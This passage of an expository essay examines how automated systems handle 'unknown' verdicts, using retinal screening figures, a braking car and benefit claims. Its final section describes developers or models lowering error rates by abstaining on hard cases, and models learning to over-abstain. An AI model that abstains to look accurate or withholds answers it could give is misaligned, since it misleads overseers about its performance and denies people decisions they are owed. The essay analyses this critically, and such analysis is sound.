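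Of the 852 people with a complete expert grading, 819 got a verdict and 33 did not, so coverage was 96.1 per cent. The system detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease (87 per cent) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (90 per cent). About a quarter of participants needed the eye drops. The clinic therefore resolved most U's on the spot by taking a better picture.

Ten of the 33 people without a verdict had the disease. If a clinic sent all 33 home, the system would have found 173 of 208 diseased patients, or 83 per cent, below the trial's target of 85. If it referred all 33, the figure would be 88 per cent.

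That difference becomes much larger without eye drops. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, used the same system on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre and did not widen anyone's pupils. A third of the patients got no verdict: 133 lacked the necessary photographs, and the software rejected the photographs of another 438. The published rates imply the following results:

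| What the clinic does with a U | Diseased patients found | Patients referred |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the patient out of the statistics | 165 of 183 (90%) | 329 of 1,145 |
| Treats it as "no disease" | 165 of 313 (53%) | 329 of 1,716 |
| Refers the patient to an eye doctor | 295 of 313 (94%) | 900 of 1,716 |

The software and the photographs are the same in every row. The last row assumes that everyone who gets a referral attends. If patients without a verdict attended at the Liberian rate, doctors would see only about 38 of the 130 who had the disease.

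Patients given a U were also somewhat more likely to have the disease (23 per cent, compared with 16 per cent of the others). A clinic that reads U as "probably fine, like most people" would be making a mistake even before it considers the harm of a missed case.

When the software cannot grade a patient's photographs, the useful fallback is an examination with widened pupils, because it supplies information that the photographs lack. Sending the same photographs to a doctor would not help much. An ophthalmologist could grade those of 1,217 patients, only 72 more than the software, and detected 78 per cent of the disease among them, while the software detected 90 per cent among the patients it could grade.

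### A vehicle at speed

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and receives a possibly false report of an obstacle 300 metres ahead. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 75 metres, so the car can wait 7.5 seconds for more evidence. After that, waiting has the same effect as deciding that the road is clear. If the obstacle is 90 metres ahead, the car can wait only half a second before braking.

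*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) simulates this kind of problem with vehicles that exchange reports about hazards, some of them untrustworthy. Vehicles that did nothing while unsure missed more hazards than vehicles forced to choose yes or no at once. Abstaining helped only when vehicles used the time to collect more reports, then acted on their best guess if still unsure. In every setting tested, these vehicles had fewer missed hazards and fewer false alarms than those forced to choose at once. The paper concludes that abstention is a waiting state with a policy for resolving it, rather than a third answer.

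The choice at the deadline depends on the stakes. If hitting an obstacle is 50 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. The lender's cut-offs would round a probability of 5 per cent to F, but here it is high enough that the car should brake. A planner that receives only T, F or U can't make this calculation, so the vehicle has to keep the probability as well.

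A slow delivery robot can stop, which is a nearly neutral action. On a motorway, a sudden stop is itself dangerous, and the third premise fails once there is no time left to wait.

### A benefit claim

Suppose a benefit office pays people who live in the country and earn less than a set amount. A claimant's residence is on record, but her employer hasn't confirmed her earnings, so the rule evaluates to U. The office pays only when the result is T, so she receives no money, just as she would if the result were F.

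U may in one respect be worse for the claimant than a refusal, because she may have nothing to appeal against while her claim is pending. A refusal usually comes with a reason and a right of appeal.

Direct evidence on benefit claims is hard to find, but *Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority* (2026) compares two policies for unsettled cases in automated governance, where a model supplies the observations and fixed rules decide. One policy denies every unknown case, and the other passes it on for review. These are the results with the Haiku language model as the observer, 30 per cent noise and an error ceiling of 1 per cent:

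| Policy for U | Cases decided automatically | Unsafe decisions | Decided cases whose verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | 100% | 0% | 14.7% |
| Pass on for review | 40.9% | 0% | 1.8% |

Denial does well on the first two measures because the system decides everything and does nothing unsafe. Its drawback shows only in the last column. The changed verdicts were presumably mostly denials of requests that should have succeeded, which a measure of unsafe approvals doesn't count. An office that tracked only improper payments would likewise miss the payments it wrongly refused.

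Under Chow's rule, an office with the lender's costs abstains when its confidence is below 90 per cent. If each delay also costs the claimant 4 in unpaid rent and borrowing, the total cost of abstaining is 5, half that of an error, and the office should never abstain. It still does because the claimant bears the added cost.

The office could instead pay unless the result is F, and reclaim the money if the earnings turn out to be too high. This policy treats "unknown" as a designated value, as LP does and K3 does not, and moves the risk from the claimant to the office. It can also harm claimants, since those who have spent the money may be unable to repay it. But the office would at least be choosing between two known risks instead of treating "unknown" as a neutral answer.

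### Abstaining on purpose

Whoever controls the threshold can abuse it. The usual error rate counts only firm verdicts, so a developer can lower it by having the system answer "unknown" in hard cases. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites an earlier review in which about 30 studies left ungradable images out of their results. Most of those researchers probably did not mean to mislead anyone, but the effect is the same as in the German clinic, where the figure rises from 53 per cent to 90.

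An owner may have a stronger motive to let a system abstain too often. A lender that leaves an application in a queue marked U has made no decision that anyone can point to, as they could if it had approved a bad loan or wrongly refused a good one. A model can also learn to abstain too often if its training penalizes errors but never abstention. The bound in "knows what it knows" learning is valuable here, even where its exact size is useless, because it counts excessive abstention as a failure even when the model makes no errors. A regulator could set a cruder version by limiting the share of U's and requiring a report of what finally happened to each one.

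An attacker can also force a system to abstain. Khani and colleagues let an imaginary adversary choose the inputs and corrupt some of the training answers. Their program still made no errors but answered fewer questions, and they conclude that an adversary "can only hurt the recall". That is reassuring for a geography quiz, but an attacker could defeat an emergency service just by stopping its answers.

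Consensus among judges is especially easy to block. With nine judges, an attacker must mislead all nine to force a wrong verdict, but needs only one dissenting judge to block every verdict. Kleene majority is harder to block because five sound judges who agree can outvote the other four.

An attacker may also want the system to answer "unknown" in order to reach the fallback. If a lender sends blurred payslips to a tired reviewer who has two minutes for each case, a forger has good reason to blur the scan. The lender can remove that advantage by asking for a clearer scan before anyone reviews the application. But honest applicants with old phones would face the same request, and the lender can't tell them from forgers by the blur.
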